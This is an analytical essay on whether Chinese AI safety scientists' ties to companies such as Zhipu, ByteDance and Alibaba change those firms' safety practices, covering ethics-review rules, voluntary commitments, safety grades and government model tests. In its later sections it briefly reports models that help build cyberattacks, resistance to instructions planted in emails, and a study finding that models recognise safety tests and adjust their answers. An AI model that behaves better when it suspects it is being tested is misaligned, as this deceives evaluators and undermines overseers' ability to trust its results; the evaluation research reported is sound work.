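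The team applied this to an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 50 on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, and beat a comparable DeepSeek model that had trained for twice as many steps. The researchers released their code and data. Tsinghua AIR counted 141 citations of the paper within two months.

The credits give a rare view of who does the work in a joint laboratory. They name 37 people, whose affiliations divide like this:

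| Role | AIR only | AIR and ByteDance | ByteDance, not AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | 0 | 5 | 24 |
| Supervision | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Everyone who did the research and engineering had a ByteDance affiliation. Five of them also belonged to AIR, including the project's leader, Yu Qiying. The four people who belonged only to AIR, including Zhang, were all supervisors. On this project, then, the laboratory consisted of a few Tsinghua researchers working within a much larger company team, supervised by senior people from both sides.

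The list of supervisors is relevant to a safety norm because it includes both Zhang and Qiao Mu, who led ByteDance's language-model team when the laboratory opened. This is about as close as a professor can get to the people who build a frontier model without taking a job at the company. How much supervising Zhang did is unclear, since a dean named on a paper may have held weekly meetings or only signed the agreement that made the project possible.

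DAPO is a paper about making models more capable. Its open release helps safety researchers, who need working systems to study how reinforcement learning goes wrong, but it equally helps every developer trying to build a stronger model. If Zhang's ties had shifted ByteDance's research towards safety, the laboratory is one of the first places where the shift should appear. Neither its stated aims nor its best-known result shows such a shift, though it may have produced safety papers that attracted less notice.

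AIR has also worked with DeepSeek. In April 2025 the two, together with Tsinghua's computer science department, presented a reward model, which scores another model's answers to guide its training. Its scores became more accurate when it had more computing time for each judgement. Good scoring could help train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it is just as useful for training one to write better code. The joint paper links researchers at Zhang's institute to DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that Zhang has ever discussed a release with Liang.

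Li Hang, ByteDance's signatory in Beijing, gave a lecture at AIR on new frontiers in artificial intelligence in the first half of 2025. People on both sides of the partnership had therefore endorsed the same red lines and demand about research budgets. Li is not among the 37 people credited on DAPO, and his signature may reflect views he held before he had any connection with Zhang's institute.

#### What a company takes from a laboratory

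Research from a university partnership can change how a company runs its main model. ByteDance has a similar arrangement with Peking University. According to ByteDance Seed's *Peking University ByteDance Doubao Large Model System Software Joint Laboratory Established*, the company's head of academic cooperation said that the partners' earlier joint research on managing very large computing clusters was already in use for Doubao. That research saved ByteDance computing power, so its engineers had good reason to adopt it. A company has less reason to adopt a test for dangerous abilities, which uses computing power and may produce an unwelcome result.

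Some safety research would still suit both partners. For example, better automatic detection of people who use Doubao to plan cyberattacks would protect ByteDance from a scandal without delaying a launch. Zhang could argue for projects like this on commercial grounds. He could also go further and ask that a third of SIA Lab's budget go to safety, in line with the demand he signed at Oxford and Beijing. He would need ByteDance's agreement, but not a board vote or a change to Doubao's release date. A published list of projects and their costs would let outsiders check the share spent on safety.

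## Advisers to companies and advisers to the state

The joint laboratory gives Zhang Ya-Qin colleagues inside ByteDance, whereas an outside adviser to a company may have only a title and an occasional meeting, and the company can ignore the advice. An adviser to the government can't give a company orders either, but the government can, and its rules also bind companies with no tie to any signatory. Xue Lan is the clearest example of an adviser to the state. He has no known tie to a frontier company through shares, a board seat or former students.

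### Alibaba's ethics committee

Alibaba formed a technology ethics committee in 2022 and announced that seven independent experts from technology, law and philosophy would join staff from the company's legal and compliance teams and from DAMO Academy, its research division. Cheng Li, then chief technology officer, headed the committee. He called it a "gatekeeper for tech innovation" in *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on Alizila, the company's news site.

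The committee's job was to write ethical rules for AI and work out how to hold people to account, especially over algorithms and privacy. Cheng talked about deepfakes, customers' personal data and recommendation systems that favour big sellers. He didn't mention weapons or loss of control, which is unsurprising because this was a shopping company and ChatGPT hadn't come out yet.

He also described two product changes: a section for new products that helps small merchants, and a service that hides customers' phone numbers from sellers. Both were in place by the time of the interview, on the eve of the committee's launch, so they don't show that the outside experts changed a product. Alizila did not name any of the seven, so readers can't tell from the interview whether any of them has signed an IDAIS statement. It also gave no timetable of meetings or plan to publish their opinions.

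The committee does have a link to Tsinghua: its head researcher, Fu Hongyu, also holds a research post at a Tsinghua centre for industrial development and environmental governance, according to the University of Hong Kong's short biography *Fu Hongyu* (2025). The biography lists his report *AI Security as A Global Public Good*. According to Singer and colleagues, Xue led the drafting of a 2024 paper on AI safety as a global public good, which several Chinese institutions published together. Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security", so these may be the same paper. If so, Xue has written about safety with the head researcher of Alibaba's ethics committee.

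Fu studies policy, though, and probably has little say over when Alibaba releases a Qwen model. Caixin's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the chief executive, Eddie Wu, created a group-wide technology committee for AI, which he heads. An outside expert who wanted to delay a Qwen release would have a better chance with Wu's committee than with the ethics committee, if they could get a hearing there.

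National rules on ethics review also cover Tencent and Ant Group, the payments company that grew out of Alibaba. Since April 2026 companies have had to register their AI ethics committees with the government and report to it every year. The rules don't require them to publish the members' names or opinions, so an outside member could help block a product at Tencent without any public record of it.

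Adviser titles are even harder to check. In their profile of Yao, Singer and colleagues describe his university posts, the Yao Class and IDAIS, but no advisory role at a company. They were writing about a safety institute, so they had little reason to list business connections. Companies listing in Hong Kong must name every director in the prospectus, but not every adviser. Zhipu promoted its "advisory team", but the summary doesn't name the members.

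### What the rules require of a company's committee

Two sets of rules govern ethics review in AI companies. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) cover all the sciences and require any organisation that works in AI to have an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas. The second set, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), is specific to AI. It builds on the first and took effect in April 2026.

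A committee needs at least seven members, including scientists in the field, people with a background in ethics or law, and people from outside the organisation. The 2023 measures don't specify how many must be outsiders. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years. The company has to provide staff and money and let the committee work independently, although it pays most of the members' salaries.

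At least five members must attend a full review, and a decision needs two-thirds of those present. With five present, four must agree, so two outside members could delay a project. With all seven present, five must agree, so delaying it takes three. Rejecting a project needs the same majority, so a minority can delay it but can't ban it. The committee may also invite other experts to give advice, but they can't vote, so a professor who wants influence is better off as a member than as a consultant.

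The AI measures apply to research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. A general-purpose chatbot easily falls under public order. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Its summary places the duty on organisations that create AI algorithms, models and systems, which all eight frontier companies do. They can set up their own committee or, if they lack a suitable one, pay an outside service centre for the review.

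The person in charge of a project submits its data sources, algorithms, testing methods, risk assessment and emergency plan to the committee. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It must review the project at least once a year and can suspend or end the work if the risks have changed. On paper, a committee has more power over a model than a Hong Kong company's independent directors do.

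The AI measures list six subjects for the committee to review: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Controllability comes closest to the IDAIS red lines. Under this heading, the committee checks whether the system copes with extreme situations, whether users can steer it and intervene, and whether the company has plans for monitoring and emergencies. A model that helped a stranger design a pathogen could pass the check on user control, because it would be doing what its user wanted. The committee could still object that the project's risks outweigh its benefits, but no article requires it to test for dangerous biological knowledge.

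Zhipu's Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee has the same name as the bodies that the 2023 measures require, so a legal duty probably explains the committee better than Zhang Peng's signature does. The ministry published the measures on 8 October 2023, about three weeks before the first IDAIS statement, so IDAIS can't explain the measures either.

### When outside experts get the last word

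For some projects, the company's own approval is not enough. The AI measures require a second review by government-appointed experts for three kinds of work:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

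The panel must include at least five respected specialists, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the company's committee can't take part. The panel checks whether the first review followed the rules and judged the risks reasonably, and the company's committee then bases its final decision on the panel's opinion. An academic on such a panel has far more power than a company adviser, because the company can't simply disregard their advice.

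The 2023 measures also require the panel to consider the needs of technological development and "the actual situation of China's S&T development". If an expert thought a model too dangerous, colleagues could therefore cite the rules to argue for going ahead.

According to China Electronics News, enterprises owned by the central government and institutions directly under it submit their applications to ministries, while all other applicants submit theirs to local authorities. Zhipu would apply in Beijing, whose city and district governments set up funds that own Zhipu shares. Tsinghua, which is under the education ministry, would apply to the central government for a project of its own.

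But frontier companies may rarely face one of these panels. The list includes models that can influence public opinion, as a popular chatbot surely can. However, the AI measures let a company skip the second review if its work already needs registration or approval under the rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and if that process includes ethical requirements. Public chatbots in China already go through registration for generative AI. The exemption saves companies from duplicate paperwork, but it also removes the outside scientists from the review of products where a signatory would most want them.

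The system is still new. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that have national AI innovation zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The programme was meant to address growing problems including algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI. If the government published companies' annual reports on their committees, the reports could eventually show how often outside members objected.

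### Meetings with executives

The signatories have also advised companies without holding any title. In March 2024 they presented the Beijing red lines to a group of officials and chief executives that included Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. Eleven months later 01.AI joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Zhipu had made in Seoul. Singer and colleagues record that MiniMax also joined then, at the Paris summit, though it isn't known to have sent anyone to the Beijing meeting. The approaching summit seems a likelier reason for both companies to sign at the same time than what Lee heard in Beijing.

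Even less is public about the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, because the organisers named neither the executives nor their companies. Days later, at the World AI Conference in the same city, an industry alliance published a revised set of voluntary safety commitments. The first version dated from December 2024, and since March 2025 a government think tank had been collecting examples of how companies carried it out. The scientists at the Shanghai meeting may have encouraged people already doing this work, but they didn't start it.

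The same week, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials. Two Americans joined them, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft. Chen was once president of Tsinghua. Two frontier companies, MiniMax and StepFun, have their headquarters in Shanghai, so he could help or hinder both. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, as he did in his public speeches, but the official account does not identify the risks they discussed.

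Longer-lasting groups also bring scientists and companies together. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-lead an expert group at the World Internet Conference (2025), a Chinese-led international organisation. Alibaba and Ant Group belong to it. Regular contact gives Zeng more chances to persuade a company than a single presentation would. But companies usually send policy staff to such groups rather than the people who train the models.

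### Xue Lan's advice to the government

Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, from outside the civil service. He has also chaired a national committee of experts on AI governance, of which Zeng is a member. The committee reported to the Ministry of Science and Technology, and in 2021 it published *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues treat it as the first significant appearance of catastrophic AI risk in Chinese policy. Xue was therefore working on the subject as a government adviser at least two years before the first IDAIS meeting.

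Xue's institute at Tsinghua makes recommendations on Chinese AI policy and studies what other governments do. Tsinghua University's *Academic Members* page for the institute lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, three of the four people who convened the first IDAIS meeting. Xue can therefore draw on them when he speaks to officials.

Xue's public remarks are mostly about governments. In April 2026 he joined US Senator Bernie Sanders and Zeng on a panel about existential threats from AI. MIRI quoted him as saying that regional and bilateral agreements were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". This fits his career as a public policy scholar, and may be why he has focused on institutions and has no known seat on a company's board.

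### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Xue presented the association, known as CnAISDA, at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. His Tsinghua institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute were the hosts, and Yao gave the keynote speech. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members:

| Kind of institution | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University, Peking University, Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
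| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Government think tanks | CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development) and CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) |

People from at least six of the eight have signed IDAIS statements. None of the eight is a company. The last two belong to the industry ministry's network. CCID has little background in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide office support or speak for industrial development.

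CnAISDA has limited powers. It represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes and can advise the government. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees, and it tested companies' models. There was no sign that CnAISDA tested models, and it could not require companies to provide them.

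Some of its members do test models. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy have run evaluations, a few of which covered extreme risks, such as whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. A company that wanted an outside test could ask one of these members directly.

Huo Fupeng runs an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. In July 2025 he told a CnAISDA session in Shanghai that several institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI describes this as the first such confirmation by an official. The planning agency's support gives the scientists a route to the people who set economic priorities, but such agencies usually want AI to expand faster.

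The association has brought some of the signatories' ideas into a semi-official setting. Its launch document called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic risks. The Venice signatories, who included Yao and Xue, had asked for the same thresholds five months earlier. However, the document addressed other countries and assigned no tasks to Chinese companies.

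### From expert advice to a binding rule

The most promising path from advice to a rule begins with Xue's committee, which called for human control of AI in 2021. The ministry it advised then led the 2023 ethics measures, which require algorithms and models to be controllable. The 2026 AI measures turned this requirement into questions that a company's committee must ask about emergency plans and users' ability to intervene. A company that breaks these measures can face penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research.

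These documents show the order of events and a resemblance between the texts, but not that the drafters took the idea from Xue's committee. The opening article of the 2026 measures cites a law, the 2023 measures and a 2022 policy on research ethics, but not the 2021 norms. Human control is also a popular principle that officials could have found in many places. Drafts with comments from the committee, or an official's account of the drafting, would be better evidence than another comparison of the wording.

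In September 2024 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published an AI safety framework. Security researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, later quoted the IDAIS Venice statement in a commentary on the framework, published in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. But the statement had almost no time to influence the framework itself, because the Venice meeting took place the same month.

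The standards that follow are a better place to look, because Chinese standards normally name their drafters in the foreword. In January 2025 TC260 drafted a plan for 24 current and future standards, which covered loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. A committee under the industry ministry published its own plan that March and aimed to finish its standards in two to three years, according to Concordia AI. If one of these standards required tests before release and listed a signatory, or someone from a signatory's institute, as a drafter, the path from advice to company practice would be much easier to trace. Many Chinese standards are only recommendations, so a regulator would also have to enforce the standard.

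### Whether advising the state matters more

A government rule can affect many companies at once. On the invented odds used earlier, one private tie has a 1 in 32 chance of changing a decision at one company. An adviser to the state would need only a 1 in 256 chance, or about 0.4%, of bringing about a rule that binds all eight frontier companies to affect as many companies on average. Xue could therefore be far less persuasive with ministers than Tang Jie is with his former students and still have more effect.

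Unlike friendship with executives, a rule can also require Moonshot and Zhipu to run the same test, so that neither loses ground to the other by waiting for the result. This helps explain why the IDAIS signatories, who know many executives, address most of their demands to governments.

China's leaders have also begun to talk more like the signatories. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision. At a study session on AI in April 2025, the Politburo called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. MIRI reports that Xi Jinping repeated this list in July 2026 and urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Singer and colleagues thought in 2025 that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

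The expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had not previously spoken in public about frontier AI safety. That July he warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. He may have picked up the signatories' concerns or reached a similar conclusion on his own. Either way, the Politburo could have heard about the danger without Xue or Yao present.

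The state has many other advisers. Zhang Ya-Qin belongs to an AI expert committee of about 170 people, which the head of China's internet regulator presented in 2024. Its chief expert is Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, according to the South China Morning Post. American companies also have delegates on it. Company founders can also speak directly to China's top leaders. Liang Wenfeng met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. Ministers may already have heard the opposite case from a founder they are proud of by the time they receive a professor's policy paper.

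The officials who write the rules have other priorities too. Ten government departments issued the 2026 AI measures, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), and each could bring its own concerns. The earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI were mainly about controlling information. The 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to assess their systems chiefly for politically sensitive content. Officials softened those rules after the draft, and the final version gave development and safety equal weight. This was two years after Xue's committee had called for human control, when the government badly wanted economic growth.

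Xue's influence so far seems fairly modest. He has helped to put human control into official language and to give China a body that discusses catastrophic risk with foreigners. The binding rules for Chinese developers still cover forbidden content, personal data and fairness far more than biological weapons. But a ministry that can make every company check its chatbot for political mistakes could also require checks for help with pathogens. It already has the committees, the registration system and the power to punish. Xue would need to persuade officials to add a test, which is easier than building all of this from nothing and probably easier than persuading eight founders one at a time.

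## Whether companies with closer ties act differently on safety

If private ties to safety scientists change companies' decisions, the companies that have them should act differently from those that don't. Xue Lan's advice to ministries would not necessarily produce such a difference, because it could lead to a rule that binds every developer. Five start-ups can be roughly compared because they all build general-purpose models under the same Chinese regulators.

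The table lists companies in order of how close their ties are, closest first. StepFun ranks above Moonshot because a co-founder's own signature is a closer tie than having been taught by a signatory. The grades in the last column come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and "Seoul" and "domestic" refer to two sets of voluntary commitments that companies made in 2024.

| Company | Closest tie | Seoul commitments | Domestic commitments | Safety framework | Dangerous-ability tests reported with latest models | Index grade |
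|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Two founders signed | Joined May 2024 | Joined | None by June 2026 | Cyberattack scores for GLM-5.3, nothing on biology | D- |
| StepFun | One co-founder signed | No record of joining | Unconfirmed | None known | None known | Not graded |
| Moonshot | Founders taught by a signatory | No record of joining | Unconfirmed | None known | None known, but it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber abilities | Not graded |
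| MiniMax | None known | Joined February 2025 | Joined | None known | None known | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | None comparable | No record of joining | Joined | None by June 2026 | Outside test of V4 Pro for loss of control | F |

The blanks for StepFun and MiniMax mean little, because companies in this industry usually disclose nothing about a model's safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including all five in the table. SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. For 813 models, or 95%, the companies had disclosed nothing about safety. They may have tested some of these privately, and a list that long must include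 many small models that nobody would test for help with weapons.

### The promise Zhipu made in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by sixteen companies, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to identify the severe risks its models might pose, set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and decide in advance what it would do if a model reached one. Each also promised to publish this as a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies chose their own thresholds, whereas the IDAIS signatories in Beijing had written five red lines for everyone, and neither document provides a penalty for violations.

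Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to join the commitments in Seoul. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the people who drew up the commitments had also approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined around the time of the Paris meeting, bringing the Chinese total to three.

Zhipu did not publish its framework on time. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, collected evidence for its index until 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, and concluded that Zhipu still had not published one. Zhipu had answered the institute's survey and could easily have pointed to a framework there. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published frameworks either, but they had not promised to in Seoul.

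This result counts against the idea that founders' signatures lead to action. A framework is a small step compared with what the IDAIS signatories want. It takes a few staff some months, it delays no model, and the company can set the thresholds as high as it likes. Zhipu's chief executive had endorsed a stricter set of demands two months before his company made the promise, and he has run the company ever since.

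Zhipu told investors in August 2026 that outside teams assess a model's high-risk abilities before the company publishes the weights, so it may already do some of the work of a safety framework without having one. A framework would also specify, before testing, which results would stop a release. Without that commitment, a company can decide which scores are acceptable after seeing them.

Companies can also weaken frameworks they have published. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. A Zhipu framework from 2025 might have been weakened too. But outsiders noticed the American companies' changes only because they could compare the old and new texts.

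### The promises made at home

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with the think tank CAICT, launched the commitments. The companies agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously (including by red-teaming), protect their data and infrastructure, be more open to outside oversight, and study the safety of frontier systems, especially agents and robots.

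Singer compared the text with the Seoul commitments and concluded that Seoul probably inspired the Chinese version, because the two are so similar, sometimes word for word. The main difference is that the Seoul text centres on thresholds, or red lines, and what a company does when a model crosses one. The Chinese text has more on data security and a clause on open-source releases. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI.

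According to Concordia AI, CAICT followed up by asking the companies to send details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples of how to assess risk. If published company by company, the replies would be more informative than anything in the table above, since they would show how many people each developer employs on safety and what they test for.

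The domestic commitments provide almost no evidence about whether ties affect companies' behaviour. Zhipu joined, but so did MiniMax and DeepSeek, which have no known signatory among their leaders. It is awkward for a Chinese company to refuse an invitation from a ministry's think tank. The Seoul list is a better test because Chinese companies could ignore it without consequences, and most did.

### From Zhang Peng's signature to Zhipu's

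Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and the company joined the Seoul commitments about ten weeks later, in May. Of all the sequences of events in China, this one looks most like norm transmission. The scientists set out a norm stricter than industry practice at a meeting Zhang attended, and his company then made a promise that no other Chinese frontier developer made.

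The simplest rival explanation is that the summit's organisers asked Zhipu, but they also asked other Chinese companies without success, so the request alone can't explain the difference. The organisers may have tried harder with Zhipu because its chief executive had just signed a statement alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In that case, the Beijing meeting would have made Zhipu easy for foreign officials to find without changing anyone's mind about safety.

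Zhipu also had commercial reasons to sign. It sold mainly to businesses, which ask for assurances that users of a free chatbot do not, and Singer ranks it third in the Chinese business market. A small start-up also gained something from appearing on the same list as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, particularly if it hoped to sell abroad. In return, Zhipu only had to sign and produce a document nine months later. DeepSeek had less to gain because it had few customers to reassure at the time.

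The founders' own opinions may also explain Zhipu's participation. Zhang may have worried about powerful AI well before March 2024 and accepted the invitations to Beijing and Seoul for that reason. Tang's signatures in Venice and on the Global Call suggest that he shared the concern. If the founders' concern was the reason, Zhipu would have joined in Seoul even without the Beijing meeting.

Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the same statement as Zhang in the same room, but ByteDance did not join in Seoul, so a signature from inside the company was evidently not enough. Unlike Zhang, who runs Zhipu, Li does not run his company, which fits the premise that a tie has to reach someone who makes the decision. MiniMax joined nine months later, although nobody from the company had signed the statement.

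Zhang's views probably mattered, because a chief executive normally approves a promise like this one. There is much less reason to think that the scientists gave him those views, because the only evidence is the order of events. Zhipu's correspondence with the British and Korean organisers could settle the question. The case for the scientists' influence would be much stronger if the company had hesitated until April, but if it had told the organisers in February that it would join, what happened in Beijing played no part in the decision. Either way, Zhipu signed, but the framework that should have followed did not appear.

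### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the only recent outside assessment that grades Zhipu and DeepSeek on the same scale. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and sent each company a survey. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to return it. Seven reviewers then graded each company in each area from A to F against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

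Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Zhipu scored 0.88, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. The reviewers failed Zhipu on risk assessment, existential safety and governance. They gave it a D- for safety frameworks, a D for sharing information, and a C- for current harms, which includes privacy, watermarking and performance on standard safety benchmarks. Alibaba got the same grades except for a D- in governance. DeepSeek failed four areas and got a D- in the other two.

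Zhipu scored higher than DeepSeek, as expected from its closer ties, but only a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba, where no employee is known to have signed an IDAIS statement. Part of Zhipu's lead is also circular, because the index gives credit for joining the Seoul commitments and for answering the institute's own survey, and Zhipu had done both. Testing whether companies that sign safety commitments behave more safely would need a measure that doesn't count signing them.

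The reviewers considered Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with some safety research built into its products and some ability to respond to incidents. But they attributed its rating largely to Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership", and said the same of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". If they are right, the grades mostly measure what the state requires of all three companies.

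Zhipu's grade also fell, from a D in the winter 2025 edition to a D-, while DeepSeek's fell from a D to an F and Alibaba's did not change. The institute added two indicators between editions, so a lower grade does not necessarily mean worse conduct. Still, the decline is disappointing for a company whose founders had been signing warnings for two years.

Two of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, also have IDAIS connections. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the two were more lenient toward a company led by fellow signatories. The company received a D-, so any leniency probably had little effect.

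### What testers found in the models

Government tests of the models are a better guide to a company's conduct than its paperwork. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with cyber abilities close to those of an Anthropic model from February. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view of its cyber abilities.

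GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most openly malicious requests, such as requests for help with sabotage, even when the testers used a published trick to get around its training. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with no malicious purpose stated and up to 300 steps per task. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. It resisted hijacking by instructions planted in emails and documents better than other open-weight models did.

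The biology and hijacking results are the best evidence that Zhipu takes more care than its Chinese rivals. They fit the idea that founders who worry about misuse put more work into refusals, but Zhipu may also have had a commercial motive, since a company selling coding agents to businesses needs agents that attackers can't hijack through an email. The refusals also matter less than they would for a model kept on a company's servers, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. CAISI therefore treats its figures as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

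Moonshot's Kimi K3 did no better on safety than GLM-5.2 where their tests overlapped. When the UK and US governments tested it together in July 2026, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, against 24% for GLM-5.2, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It never took full control of the target, the most serious stage, which the best American models reached on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. Moonshot, founded by Tang's students, and the developer of GLM-5.2, founded by Tang, had both released models that would help build an attack when asked.

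DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier when CAISI (2026) tested it in April. A less capable model can do less damage whatever its developer thinks about safety, so differences in ability make it harder to compare how careful the companies are.

Chinese and private tests add a little evidence. In July 2025, CAICT rated one model as "controllable" risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk, out of 15 from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The other two presumably did worse. CAICT published most of its findings without naming the models, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* pointed out, so nobody can use them to rank the companies. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance services, included MiniMax's older M2 model in a red-teaming exercise described in TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. None of these tests covered StepFun.

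A good test result is also weaker evidence of how a model will behave with customers if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, put models into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they recognised the test and adjusted their answers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Good results therefore call for more caution with Kimi than with GLM.

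### Two Zhipu releases, two months apart

Zhipu handled two releases differently in the summer of 2026, although its founders, signatures and university ties were the same for both. In June it published GLM-5.2 with open weights and no visible hesitation, but in August it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, citing safety.

Zhipu used its June launch of GLM-5.2 to argue against holding models back. Days after the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model, *GLM-5.2 Is Out* (2026) called the sudden restriction of certain frontier models "deeply regrettable" and said the path to AGI "must never be enclosed by high walls". It presents full openness as a principle. The timing also gave Zhipu a very good opportunity to win over developers who had just lost access to an American product. Zhipu published no results for the model's cyber abilities or its safeguards,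 so CAISI had to measure both itself.

On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but said users would have to wait about two weeks for the weights while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that a small group of launch partners would get the model first, that only verified users would get its most sensitive cybersecurity functions, and that other systems would screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations".

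Zhipu released the weights on 28 August, fourteen days after the announcement. Moonshot had planned a similar gap for Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July with the weights due by the 27th. Zhipu's delay was therefore not unusually long, but its public explanation for the delay was new.

#### Why Zhipu waited in August

The founders signed in 2024 and 2025, so their signatures alone cannot explain why Zhipu acted differently in August than in June. Something that changed over the summer must be at least part of the explanation.

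GLM-5.3 is much more capable than GLM-5.2, although Zhipu built it on the same base and improved it only through further training. Its cyber skills "developed faster than we expected" during that training, according to the *GLM-5.3* model card. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, compared with 32.2 for Kimi K3. In another test, which allowed six hours per task, it completed 130 attacks, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Zhipu expected some improvement, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately trained the model for this kind of work.

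A founder's support for a safety norm could still matter here. The Venice statement, which Tang signed, calls for light testing below an early-warning threshold and much more above it. Zhipu's quick release of GLM-5.2 and its pause to consider GLM-5.3 are consistent with this rule. Tang was also close to the work. The model card's requested citation is a technical report on GLM-5 that lists him last among its many authors, the position that usually goes to the senior scientist. But the Venice statement also calls for a safety case before deployment, and Zhipu published scores showing how dangerous the model was without any results showing how well the safeguards held.

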